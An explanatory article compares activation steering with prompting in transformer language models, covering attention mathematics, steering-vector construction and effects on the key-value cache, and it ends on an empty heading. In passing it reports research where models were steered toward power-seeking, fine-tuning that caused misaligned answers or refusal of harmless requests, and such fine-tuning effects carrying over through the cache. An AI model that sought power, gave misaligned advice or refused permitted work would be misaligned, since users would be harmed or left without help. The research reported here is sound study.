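# How steering a language model's activations differs from prompting it

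## What are the two ways of giving a model a concept?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. There are two ways to bring a concept, such as bread, into that continuation. The ordinary way is to write the word in the input. A user types "Tell me about bread", and the model replies about bread. The other way is to change the numbers inside the model while it processes the input. For example, a user types a sentence about an old clock on a wall, and a researcher adds a list of numbers to those inside the model as it processes that sentence. If the researcher has chosen the list well, the model starts to write about loaves and baking, though the word "bread" appears nowhere in its input.

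The first way is prompting, which means putting information or instructions into the model's input as text. The second is activation steering, or steering, which means changing the model's activations while it runs. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. Neither method changes the model's weights, the fixed numbers produced by training, so any difference between the two must come from where the concept enters the computation.

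### Inside a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that works on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "bread" is usually one token, while a rare word may take three or four. For each token in the vocabulary, the model learns an embedding during training, which is a vector, or list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in some of the early work on steering, each embedding has 1,600 numbers.

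A prompt of ten tokens therefore enters the model as ten vectors, one at each position. They then go through a stack of layers. A layer doesn't replace the vector at a position; it computes something and adds the result on. For that reason researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream: every layer reads it and adds to it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give the two additions of a layer as

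$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ when it enters layer $\ell$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that handles each position by itself. Attention is the step that carries information from one position to another, and the subscript $1{:}i$ marks its one restriction: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

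Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and so gets three further vectors, a query $q = W_Q h$ for the position that is doing the reading, and a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$ for every position $j$ that it can read. Query against key decides how much a position counts. The value is what the head takes from it. The output of the head is a weighted average of the values:

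$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

with $d_k$ the number of entries in a key. Suppose, to keep it small, that a head has only two positions to read, "about" and "bread", and that the scores inside the exponential come out at 0 and 2. Then the weights are 1 and roughly 7.4, and the head takes about 88% of its output from the value at "bread" and 12% from the value at "about". The shares always add up to 100%, so positions compete: a higher score for one word means less from the others.

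After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax (the same exponentiate-and-divide step as in attention) turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred of these steps. To avoid reprocessing the whole text each time, the model stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache. The first pass over the input, called prompt processing, fills this cache.

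In the prompt "Tell me about bread", the word "bread" has its own position, with an embedding at the bottom of the stack and keys and values at every layer. A steering vector for bread shifts the residual stream at positions that other tokens already occupy, from a chosen layer upwards. In Zhu and Zhu's terms, prompting adds token representations and steering modifies existing ones.

### Making a vector for "bread"

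Most methods for finding the list of numbers assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, so that moving an activation further along the direction means more of the concept. The idea is older than transformers. In word vectors from 2013, subtracting "queen" from "king" gave much the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man".

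No model comes with a dictionary of its directions, so researchers find them by subtraction. They run the model on texts that have the concept and on texts that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and take the difference between the two averages. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write this difference in means as

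$$z = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} a_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{c'}|}\sum_{x \in D_{c'}} a_\ell(x)$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of texts with the concept (harmful requests, in their example), $D_{c'}$ is the contrasting set (harmless requests), and $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of text $x$. The result $z$ is the steering vector. An activation holds a lot of information besides the concept, such as grammar, chat formatting and the fact that a question has just ended. Whatever the two sets share cancels out, ideally leaving only the concept. This is more likely when the sets are closely matched. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) therefore used pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical up to the last answer letter, with one letter standing for the desired behaviour and the other for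 its opposite.

Bread has no opposite. *Sycophantic* and *blunt* make a pair, but there is no text that is about the reverse of bread. An early way round this appears in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), which subtracts the average activation over a sample of general training text. The recipe behind many of the experiments on whether models can notice steering is of the same family. It comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lindsey gave the model a user's turn of the form "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the residual stream at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply begins. Doing this for 100 ordinary words (desks, gondolas, vinegar, patience and so on) and averaging gave a baseline. The vector for bread, one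 of 50 test words, is then

$$z_{\text{bread}} = a_\ell(\text{“Tell me about bread.”}) \;-\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} a_\ell(\text{“Tell me about } w\text{.”})$$

So the steering vector itself comes from a prompt. By the time the model processes the colon, attention has carried information about bread there from the word's own position. The vector is that information minus what an average word would have contributed. As a result, subtracting the bread vector has no obvious meaning, as Lindsey notes, whereas subtracting a sycophancy vector makes a model less flattering.

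It also matters that the reading comes just before the reply. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the method of adding vectors fixed and varied only the text and the position from which they took the activations. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks such as making answers mention coffee or use many emoji, and counted a success when the answer showed the target and stayed readable. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over answers that actually displayed the behaviour succeeded 20% of the time. A good steering vector, on this evidence, encodes what the model is about to do more than what the text already contains. Lindsey's bread vector is then probably closer to "about to talk about bread" than to "bread has come up", and Lindsey says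 something similar of the vectors in the study. (Ye and colleagues scored only what the steered models wrote, and none of them was a Claude model, so this is suggestive and no more.)

### Adding it back

Steering with the finished vector is one addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha z$$

The residual stream $h$ at some layer and position becomes $h'$, and the model continues as if it had computed $h'$ itself. The number $\alpha$ is the strength. The equation does not specify the layer, the positions, the strength, or how long the addition goes on.

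The effect of a steering vector depends heavily on the layer where it is added. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added a "wedding" vector to GPT-2-XL at one layer at a time and counted the completions that contained wedding words. The vector had an effect even at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Its effect weakened at later layers. Panickssery and colleagues found that the 13th layer or one close to it worked best in the smaller of two Llama 2 chat models. Lindsey made and added each vector at the same layer, so a good layer in that study is one where the concept is both easy to read off and easy to act on, and it is hard to tell how much each of these contributes.

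Strength is the choice that has no counterpart in a prompt. A researcher can raise $\alpha$ by a tenth, whereas a token, as Turner and colleagues point out, is either in the text or not. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) treats raising $\alpha$ as a trade-off between the effect on the concept and the distortion of the model's next-token predictions, and Panickssery and colleagues kept to small multipliers because larger ones made the text worse. Values of $\alpha$ can't be compared directly between studies, because the size of the vector added to the residual stream is $\alpha$ times the length of $z$, and that length varies. Lindsey used strengths of 1 to 8 in one experiment and 1 to 16 in others, and Turner and colleagues mostly searched between 3 and 20.

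The choice of positions also determines how long the steering lasts, since each new token brings a new position. Turner and colleagues added their vector only at the start of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt until the reply ended. Depending on the experiment, Lindsey added a vector either on the tokens of one sentence or from just before the question to the end of the answer. Most methods use one vector and one strength wherever they intervene, which Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, call constant activation steering, or "constant steering" for short here.

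Even when all four choices are fixed, the result varies with the input. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to overlap between concept directions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model has to represent more concepts than that. Because the directions overlap, a push towards bread is also a small push towards or away from other concepts, and which of those matter depends on the input.

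### Where steering came from, and why it gets compared with prompting

An earlier form of steering appeared in image generation, where researchers in 2016 could add a smile to a face by shifting activations along a "smiling" direction. For language models, Turner and colleagues cite a 2020 system that used a separate classifier to push activations towards a topic, and 2022 work that found a vector for each sentence by running a new optimisation each time. Their own method, activation addition, came out in August 2023 and needed only two prompts and a subtraction. When they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to GPT-2-XL's activations, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Contrastive activation addition followed in December. It used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one, which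 averaged out much of the noise, and was applied to models trained for conversation.

Steering and prompting both change what a model writes without retraining it, so researchers compared them from the start. Turner and colleagues hoped steering could produce text that prompting couldn't. They argued that if nothing in the training text was both eloquent and mathematical, there may be no prompt that elicits eloquent mathematics, but adding two vectors might. Their measurements also favoured steering. When they tried to make the output of OPT, a Meta model not trained to follow instructions, less toxic, a prompt raised its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200 and a vector lowered it to 0.112. Panickssery and colleagues got more mixed results with the larger Llama 2 chat model. The average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans rose from 0.57 to 0.79 with a system prompt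 (standing instructions ahead of the conversation), to 0.83 with a vector, and to 0.93 with both. When they tried to increase sycophancy, the prompt raised the score slightly, but the vector slightly lowered it.

Prompting later beat every steering method in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark run on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A likely reason is that developers now train their models heavily to follow written instructions, but not to follow vectors. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) gives this heavy instruction training as the reason for treating prompts as the baseline to beat.

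Benchmark scores don't show whether steering and prompting are fundamentally the same. That depends on three questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether the computation differs once attention has processed a prompted word, which has its own position, or a steering vector, which doesn't. The second is whether the effects differ, or whether a well-made vector could reproduce anything a prompt does to the output. The third is whether the model can distinguish the two methods. Even if a vector and a prompt led to identical text, the model might answer differently when someone asks it where the idea of bread came from.

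## How does attention handle an added word and an added vector?

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions in a transformer, so a word in the prompt can influence the reply only through attention. A steering vector can also act without attention, because it stays in the residual stream at the position where the researcher added it, and the MLPs at that position receive it directly. But it passes through attention in every later layer too, and the algebra for a single head is quite different for a word and a vector.

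### An added word takes a share of the attention

Take a head that reads some text with unnormalised weights $a_j$ and values $v_j$, and whose output is $o$. Now put a few prompt tokens in front of the text and give them the index $p$. The softmax runs over all the tokens together, and the sum splits into two groups:

$$o' = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j + \sum_p a_p v_p}{\sum_j a_j + \sum_p a_p} = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\,o_p, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_p a_p}{\sum_j a_j + \sum_p a_p}$$

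Here $o_p$ is the output the head would give if it attended only to the prompt tokens, and $\lambda$ is the share of attention those tokens receive. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) derives this for prefix tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a few extra keys and values to put before the text's own at every layer. The derivation doesn't depend on where the extra keys and values come from, so it also holds for ordinary words.

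Every term of $\lambda$ contains the query, so the added word's share of the head's output differs from one reading position to the next. Suppose a system prompt tells the model to answer in French, and we look only at the token "French". The text is the two-token example from before, with "bread" scoring 2 and "about" scoring 0, so their weights are 7.39 and 1. At one position, perhaps where the model is about to start a new word, "French" also scores 2, so $\lambda = 7.39/15.78$, or 47%. At another, perhaps halfway through a word, "French" scores −2 and the text tokens score the same as before, so $\lambda = 0.135/8.52$, or 1.6%. Heyman and Vandeputte observed this kind of unevenness in real completions.

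A longer prompt can partly make up for low scores. Ten tokens that each score −2 together get 14% of the attention. But $\lambda$ can't exceed 1, so the new output always lies between $o$ and $o_p$. Even a very emphatic instruction can't push the output past $o_p$, which is what the head would return if it attended only to the instruction.

When "French" scores 2, the share of "bread" falls from 88% to 47% and the share of "about" from 12% to 6%. "Bread" still gets 7.4 times as much as "about". Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, state this as a general limit. If $A_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ gives to text token $j$, then with a prefix in front it becomes

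$$A'_{ij} = (1-\lambda_i)\,A_{ij}$$

An added word reduces the attention on every text token by the same factor. Even a learned prefix, whose vectors needn't correspond to any real word, only dilutes attention to the text tokens in the layer where it acts, without changing their attention relative to one another. In a test on the first layer of LLaMA, Meta's open model, the relative attention over the text stayed the same.

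### An added vector shifts queries, keys and values

The steering vector scaled by its strength is $r = \alpha z$. Suppose a researcher adds $r$ to the head's input at every position the head can read, including the query position. The three matrices are linear, so the query becomes $q + W_Q r$, each key becomes $k_j + W_K r$ and each value becomes $v_j + W_V r$.

The values are the easy part. Attention shares add up to 1, so adding $W_V r$ to every value adds exactly $W_V r$ to the average, whatever the shares are. The scores take one more line. Before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the new score of token $j$ is

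$$(q + W_Q r)^\top (k_j + W_K r) = q^\top k_j + q^\top W_K r + (W_Q r)^\top k_j + (W_Q r)^\top W_K r$$

The second and fourth terms come from the shifted keys, and neither depends on $j$. They move all the scores up or down by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax. (If the scores 2 and 0 become 3 and 1, the shares are still 88% and 12%.) Hold the query fixed for a moment, so that the third term disappears too, and the whole effect of the vector on the head is

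$$o' = o + W_V r$$

The added word contributes $\lambda o_p$, which varies with the query and is bounded, whereas the added vector contributes $W_V r$, which is the same at every reading position and doubles when $\alpha$ doubles.

The third term, $(W_Q r)^\top k_j$, does differ between tokens, and it moves attention. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, give the change as a ratio between any two tokens $i$ and $j$:

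$$\frac{a'_i}{a'_j} = \frac{a_i}{a_j}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q r)^\top (k_i - k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Suppose the shifted query lowers the score of "bread" by 1 and raises the score of "about" by 1, so that both score 1 and each gets 50% of the attention. A prompt token couldn't make their shares equal within a single layer. But the exponential factor doesn't contain $q$, so the vector shifts attention towards the same tokens at every query position. Torop and colleagues steer only queries and values, with a separate vector and strength for each, because shifting the keys has no effect.

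### Normalisation and position encoding

These results are exact for a vector added just before the head computes its queries, keys and values. Ordinary steering adds the vector earlier, in the residual stream, and two further operations then make the results inexact.

The first is normalisation. Current models rescale the residual stream at each position to a standard size before attention uses it, roughly by dividing the vector by its own length. Suppose $r$ has length 5 and is at right angles to two activations, one of length 10 and one of length 40. Adding $r$ changes their lengths to 11.2 and 40.3. When both are scaled to length 1, the first has a component of 0.45 along $r$ and the second has 0.12. The keys therefore shift by different amounts, so the shifts no longer cancel. The addition also shrinks the original content, by 11% at the first position and by less than 1% at the second.

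Rotary position encoding, which most open models use, also breaks the cancellation. It rotates queries and keys, two dimensions at a time, by angles proportional to their positions, so that a score depends on the distance between the two tokens. This turns $W_K r$ with the rest of the key, by a different angle at each position. If a pair of dimensions turns by one radian per token, and the query and the shift point the same way in it before rotation, the shift adds its full amount to the score at distance 0, 54% of it at distance 1, and −42% at distance 2. Many other pairs turn so slowly that the shift's contribution is almost constant over a sentence. Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their equations and say that the argument extends to it with minor changes. That is true of a vector added to the keys after the rotation, but not of one added to the residual stream, which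 is rotated with the keys.

Values are not rotated, but they are computed from normalised activations. So in a real model, the value shift is nearly constant where activations have similar lengths, and the claim that key shifts do nothing is only approximately true.

### When only some positions carry the vector

Researchers often leave part of the context unsteered, such as the prompt or everything outside one sentence. In such cases the key shift matters even without normalisation or rotary encoding, because only the steered tokens get it. Their scores rise by $\delta = q^\top W_K r/\sqrt{d_k}$ and the other scores stay where they are. If the steered tokens had a share $\sigma$ of the attention before, then with the query still fixed

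$$\sigma' = \frac{e^{\delta}\sigma}{e^{\delta}\sigma + 1 - \sigma}, \qquad o' = \sum_j A'_j v_j + \sigma'\, W_V r$$

where $A'_j$ are the new shares. Steer only "about" in the example, with $\delta = 1$, and its share goes from 12% to 27%. The head's output then gains 27% of $W_V r$. For a query that makes $\delta = -1$, the share drops to 5%, and so does the contribution of the vector.

This looks a lot like prompting, because the steered share $\sigma'$ depends on the query just as $\lambda$ does, and a later position that doesn't attend to the steered tokens gets nothing from them through this head. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can give exactly the same head output as adding a prompt token. The obvious remaining difference is that the vector shares the steered token's key and value with what the token already held, such as the word "about".

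Zhu and Zhu also ask how much stronger the steering must be if one position has to do the work of many. If the attention weights stay as they were, strength $\alpha$ at all the positions in a set $S$ is equivalent, for this head and this query, to a strength of

$$\beta = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

at position $j$ alone. To replace steering on both tokens of the example, "bread" would need 1.14 times the strength and "about" 8.4 times. The attention weights do change, of course, and the bound that Zhu and Zhu give on the resulting error grows with the size of the key shift. They tested the formula on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, by comparing a vector at 128 positions with the same vector at one. Over 100 examples, the strength from the formula gave the smallest average difference in head output of all the strengths they tried. But $\beta$ depends on the query, so no one value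 can be right for every head and every later token.

### Keeping attention on the tokens that matter

The shift of attention can damage a model's replies. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied it by adding vectors to queries only, so that steering could act in a layer only through $(W_Q r)^\top k_j$. Without steering, fewer than 30 tokens in texts of about 250 received 80% of a head's attention. The paper calls these the focus tokens and the rest the tail tokens. Steering often moved attention from focus to tail, and stronger steering moved more of it. In one example, an arithmetic problem stated the price of a pizza, but a model steered towards power-seeking replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided.

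Query steering works by shifting attention to some extent. If the steering vector were orthogonal to all the differences between keys, the exponential factor in the ratio above would be 1, so attention would not change and the vector would have no effect. Even removing only the directions that account for the first 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

Luo and colleagues therefore remove less. Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), collects the differences $k_a - k_b$ between focus tokens $a$ and tail tokens $b$ on a sample of ordinary tasks. It finds the few directions that account for 90% of the size of those differences, measured by their squares, and puts them in the columns of a matrix $U$. It then projects the query vector $r_q$ away from them:

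$$\tilde r_q = (I - UU^\top)\, r_q$$

The method does this only in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb the balance most. Attention can still move from one focus token to another. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with contrastive activation addition as an example of residual-stream steering.

| Method | Power-seeking (1 to 4) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Science questions (ARC) | School maths (GSM8K) |
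|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 2.49 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |

The first two columns of scores measure steering, and the last two measure its effect on the model's other abilities. SKOP keeps nearly all of the effect of query steering and avoids most of the loss in other abilities. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the other methods, because each strength was set to get the most steering and the other abilities were then measured at that strength. Still, SKOP preserved the other abilities better across the whole range of strengths tested.

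Long texts are a harder test because they have far more tail tokens to draw attention away. Luo and colleagues tested one model on one formatting task, hiding a fact in 16,000 tokens and steering the model to put its answer in quotation marks. The model retrieved the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with plain query steering, and 88.2% with SKOP. SKOP also did better than plain query steering on the quotation marks, at 71.6% against 36.4%, although it was slightly behind at 1,000 tokens.

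Changes in attention seem to matter much less to the intended effect when steering is done in the residual stream. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three open models towards or away from refusing requests while freezing every attention score at its unsteered value. Steering performance fell by only 8.83%. Most of the effect must therefore have come through the values and the MLPs, which a vector in the residual stream can reach directly, unlike a vector in the queries. The study covers only one behaviour and does not establish what causes the loss of other abilities. The poor maths score of contrastive activation addition may come from displaced attention, distorted values, or something in the MLPs. Luo and colleagues leave the residual stream to future work because a vector there changes all three at once.

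### What a prompt can change across many layers

It would be easy to conclude from Petrov and colleagues' limit that a prompt can't affect how a model reads the text after it. That's wrong for any model with more than one layer. In the first layer the ratios among the text tokens do stay fixed, but the outputs of that layer change. With one prompt token, text position $i$ now has $(1-\lambda_i)t_i + \lambda_i\mu$ where it used to have $t_i$, with $\mu$ the value vector of the prompt token. Petrov and colleagues follow this into the second layer, leaving out MLPs, residual connections and normalisation to keep the algebra short. With $H = W_Q^\top W_K$ from the second layer, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ (again before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$) is

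$$\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + \lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third term depends on the content of token $j$, so it can favour one text token over another. It also has the same form as the steering term $(W_Q r)^\top k_j$, with $\mu$ in place of $r$. In effect, the prompt steers the second layer's query, with a strength $\lambda_i$ that varies by position. The formula $o' = (1-\lambda)o + \lambda o_p$ still holds in deep layers, but there $o$ is the head's output over text whose activations the prompt has already altered.

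The order of prompt and text matters too. If the instruction comes after the text, causal attention leaves the text's activations unchanged. The instruction tokens attend to the text, so their keys and values in deeper layers contain some information about it. Petrov and colleagues' results don't necessarily cover this case, and they leave open whether such prompts can do more.

No prompt can change $H$, the learned rule by which queries match keys. Petrov and colleagues looked for the consequences in small transformers trained on sequences of digits. A one-layer model trained to sort digits in ascending order got 91% of sequences right. Retraining the model's weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while training a prefix for the same task gave 0%. More layers helped only when the model had already learned the operations the new task needed. They trained a 40-layer model to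 sort in ascending order, sort in descending order, add 1 and add 2. A prefix then got it to combine ascending sorting with adding 1, a task it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. On a task that required counting how often each digit occurs, the best result was 1%. In a four-layer model with the same training, a small weight update solved the counting task 92% of the time, and a prefix with the same number of trainable values never did.

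A prefix can reproduce anything an ordinary prompt in front of the text can do, so if no prefix works, no wording will either. The experiments show only that training didn't find a prefix that works, which is slightly weaker than showing that none exists. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) also argues that some limits of prompting disappear only when the weights change, using Bayesian theory, in which a prompt is evidence that the trained model conditions on. But it's unclear how often a large model meets these limits. Petrov and colleagues used toy problems and say that the extension to large models is still open. A later paper, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), examines whether prompting can change a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily, and its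 title suggests that for some transformers it can.

The limit hardly matters for getting a large model to write about bread or answer in French, since it has already learned to do both. The digit models behaved the same way with tasks they had already learned. A one-layer model was trained on four tasks with nothing in the input to indicate which to do, and it picked each about a quarter of the time. With a suitable prefix, it did the chosen task with 90 to 98% accuracy. Each task's prefix moved the attention output at the last input position into a separate cluster, which was apparently enough for the MLP to select the right answer from those the attention heads had already computed.

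## What does each leave in the key-value cache?

A transformer computes each position once and then discards its residual stream. It keeps only a key and a value for each head at each layer, and later positions can attend only to these. How long a word in the prompt or a steering vector keeps affecting later positions therefore depends on what it leaves in the key-value cache.

The model processes all the input tokens in parallel. For each token of the reply, it then adds one set of keys and values to the cache at every layer and reads all the earlier ones. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) identifies the memory bandwidth needed for these reads as the limit on speed during the reply. The model doesn't cache queries, because it uses each one only while processing that query's own position.

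For Llama-3.1-8B, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, give 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (each shared by four query heads) and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token takes up

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

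where the first 2 stands for a key and a value. That is 4 KiB per layer. A steering vector for this model has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8 KiB, and the program needs only one copy however long the conversation gets. An instruction of 100 tokens takes 12.5 MiB, or 1,600 times as much.

That is still a small part of the total. A conversation of 4,096 tokens fills 512 MiB, of which the instruction is 2.4%, and *On representation steering* concludes from similar figures that memory is a weak reason to prefer vectors. (Its worked example assumes keys and values of 64 numbers per layer, while Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of each. The vector is therefore about 0.0015% of the cache and not 0.02%, which doesn't affect the argument.)

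### What a vector can't reach

If a user writes "bread" in the prompt, the cache gets new entries at all 32 layers. If a researcher instead adds a bread vector after layer 16, at a position that holds the word "clock", the cache gets no extra entries. By then the model has already stored that position's keys and values for layers 1 to 16, so those are the ordinary ones for "clock". Layers 17 to 32 compute theirs from the changed residual stream. Half of the position's 128 KiB therefore reflects the original text, and the other half reflects a mixture of clock and bread.

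The change also spreads to later positions, starting one layer higher. A later, unsteered token enters layer 17 with its usual residual stream, so its key and value there are unchanged. But in layer 17 it attends to the steered position, so from layer 18 on its keys and values can carry information about bread. The change doesn't spread to lower layers. Layer 10, for example, reads only layer-10 keys and values, which the vector hasn't affected.

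The concept can reach the layers below the steered one only if the model writes it. If steering makes the model produce "loaf", the program feeds that token back in as input, and "loaf" gets ordinary cache entries at every layer. If the vector only raises the probability of "loaf" from 1% to 5% and the program picks another word, the concept doesn't reach those lower layers.

At each step of a reply, Sun and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 24 or 28 towards a chosen persona, then looked at the same layer one step later. With their main method, the activations had moved back by 98 to 100% of the push, in nearly the opposite direction. The architecture alone predicts this return, except where the push has changed the word, because a push at layer 28 changes nothing that layer 28 will read at the next position. Sun and colleagues, however, describe the return as a restoring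 force in the model.

A vector that conveys a persona may lose little by not reaching the lower layers. Sun and colleagues had the model answer as a deadpan nurse while they overwrote part of its cache with entries from a run in which it played an anxious beginner programmer. Overwriting layers 1 to 8 produced none of the programmer's typical phrases. Overwriting layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 per 100 words, and overwriting all layers produced 24.8, with more repetition. The test had only ten short replies per condition, all to one question about a sourdough starter, and the transplanted entries included the programmer's own reply. The results might well differ for a quotation or a phone number, where the exact tokens matter.

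### Turning the vector on and off

If the vector is added only during prompt processing, it directly affects the first word of the reply, because the last prompt position supplies that word's probabilities. The reply's tokens then compute their queries without the vector, but above layer 16 they use altered keys and values whenever they attend to the prompt. As with the partly steered context in the previous section, the vector's contribution depends on the share of attention that the steered tokens get. If a head spread its attention evenly, a steered prompt of 20 tokens would get half of it after 20 tokens of reply and 10% after 180. Only experiments that vary the number of steered tokens can show how fast the effect fades, because real heads don't spread their attention evenly and the reply's own cache entries pass on some of the effect. *On representation steering* notes that edits to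 prompt tokens add no computation per generated token.

If the vector acts only during the reply, the prompt's entries are the same as without steering. If steering starts at the position of the reply's first token, the model chooses that token before steering begins. Each token from that position on adds a set of entries that is altered above layer 16. If the researcher stops steering after 50 tokens, those 50 sets remain, along with anything the model has written about bread.

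Steering throughout a conversation changes the cached keys and values at every position in the layers above 16. As long as all the keys carry the same shift, most of it cancels. Once the researcher removes the vector, new positions lack the shift, so it no longer cancels. Switching the vector off therefore doesn't return the model to its starting state, and the altered entries still in the cache can disrupt later turns. Sun and colleagues cite Kang and others (2026), who call this "K/V-cache contamination" and treat it as a cause of incoherence in steered dialogues.

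In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) measured the effects of such leftovers, though they used fine-tuning instead of a steering vector. They fine-tuned three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, let the fine-tuned model process the prompt, and had the original model write the reply from that cache. Habits of style, such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly carried over to the original model, while skills such as extracting records from a text mostly did not. Broader tendencies fell in between, and some carried over only when the cache entries for the reply also came from the fine-tuned model. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after training on bad medical advice. The original model gave none by itself, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when both the prompt and reply entries came from the fine-tuned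 model. Most of the effect came from a few positions, mainly the chat formatting tokens and the last token of the prompt.

Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning may act like learned steering written into the prompt, which activates behaviour the original model could already produce. A single steering vector probably leaves a weaker record in the cache than their fine-tuning, which changed every layer and so altered the entries in the lower layers too. The comparison is also limited because most of the habits vanished when the fine-tuned model wrote its reply from the original model's cache, whereas Panickssery and colleagues got clear effects from vectors added only after the prompt.

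A change is hard to remove from the cache afterwards. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a rule, such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", together with an order's status. After the models had processed the prompt, Li replaced the keys and values of the status with those of a different status. The models still acted on the old one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement produced none of the change in the decision that processing the new text from scratch would have produced, while recomputing everything after the status produced all of it. Later tokens, mostly punctuation and line breaks, already held the conclusion ("shipped, so refuse"), and the models based their decision on them. Transplanting the entries at just eight such positions produced 74 to 79% of the change. If the model reasoned in writing before it decided, replacing the status alone could be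 enough, because the model read the status again.

Li didn't test steering vectors, but the same should hold for a vector added to one sentence. Even if you restored that sentence's ordinary cache entries, the entries for everything after it would still contain traces of the vector. To remove them all, you would have to recompute the cache from the first steered position onwards.

### Rebuilding the cache from the text

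Programs often discard caches. A server that runs short of memory drops the least recently used blocks. An agent program may delete old material from the middle of its context, and *Callo* (2026) explains that this invalidates the stored entries of all later tokens, even though those tokens are the same. In both cases the program processes the text again. Reprocessing doesn't harm a prompt, since the same tokens in the same order give the same entries.

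A cache rebuilt from text lacks the steering's changes unless the program has kept the vector, layer, strength and positions and applies them again. Otherwise, only the words that the steering produced remain. If the bread vector led the model to mention loaves in a reply about the clock, the rebuilt cache has entries for "loaves", but none of its entries are altered at any layer. *KV-LTM* (2026), a design for giving personal assistants a long-term memory, defines the saved state of a session as the result of a fresh pass over its text, including the assistant's replies. This definition excludes the steering's changes to the cache.

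A server could also make the reverse mistake, reusing entries from a steered conversation in an unsteered one that begins with the same words. The serving program vLLM identifies a stored block by a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of its tokens and all the tokens before them, according to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025). Steered and unsteered entries for the same text would therefore have the same hash unless someone includes the steering in it.

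### Storing a text as a cache

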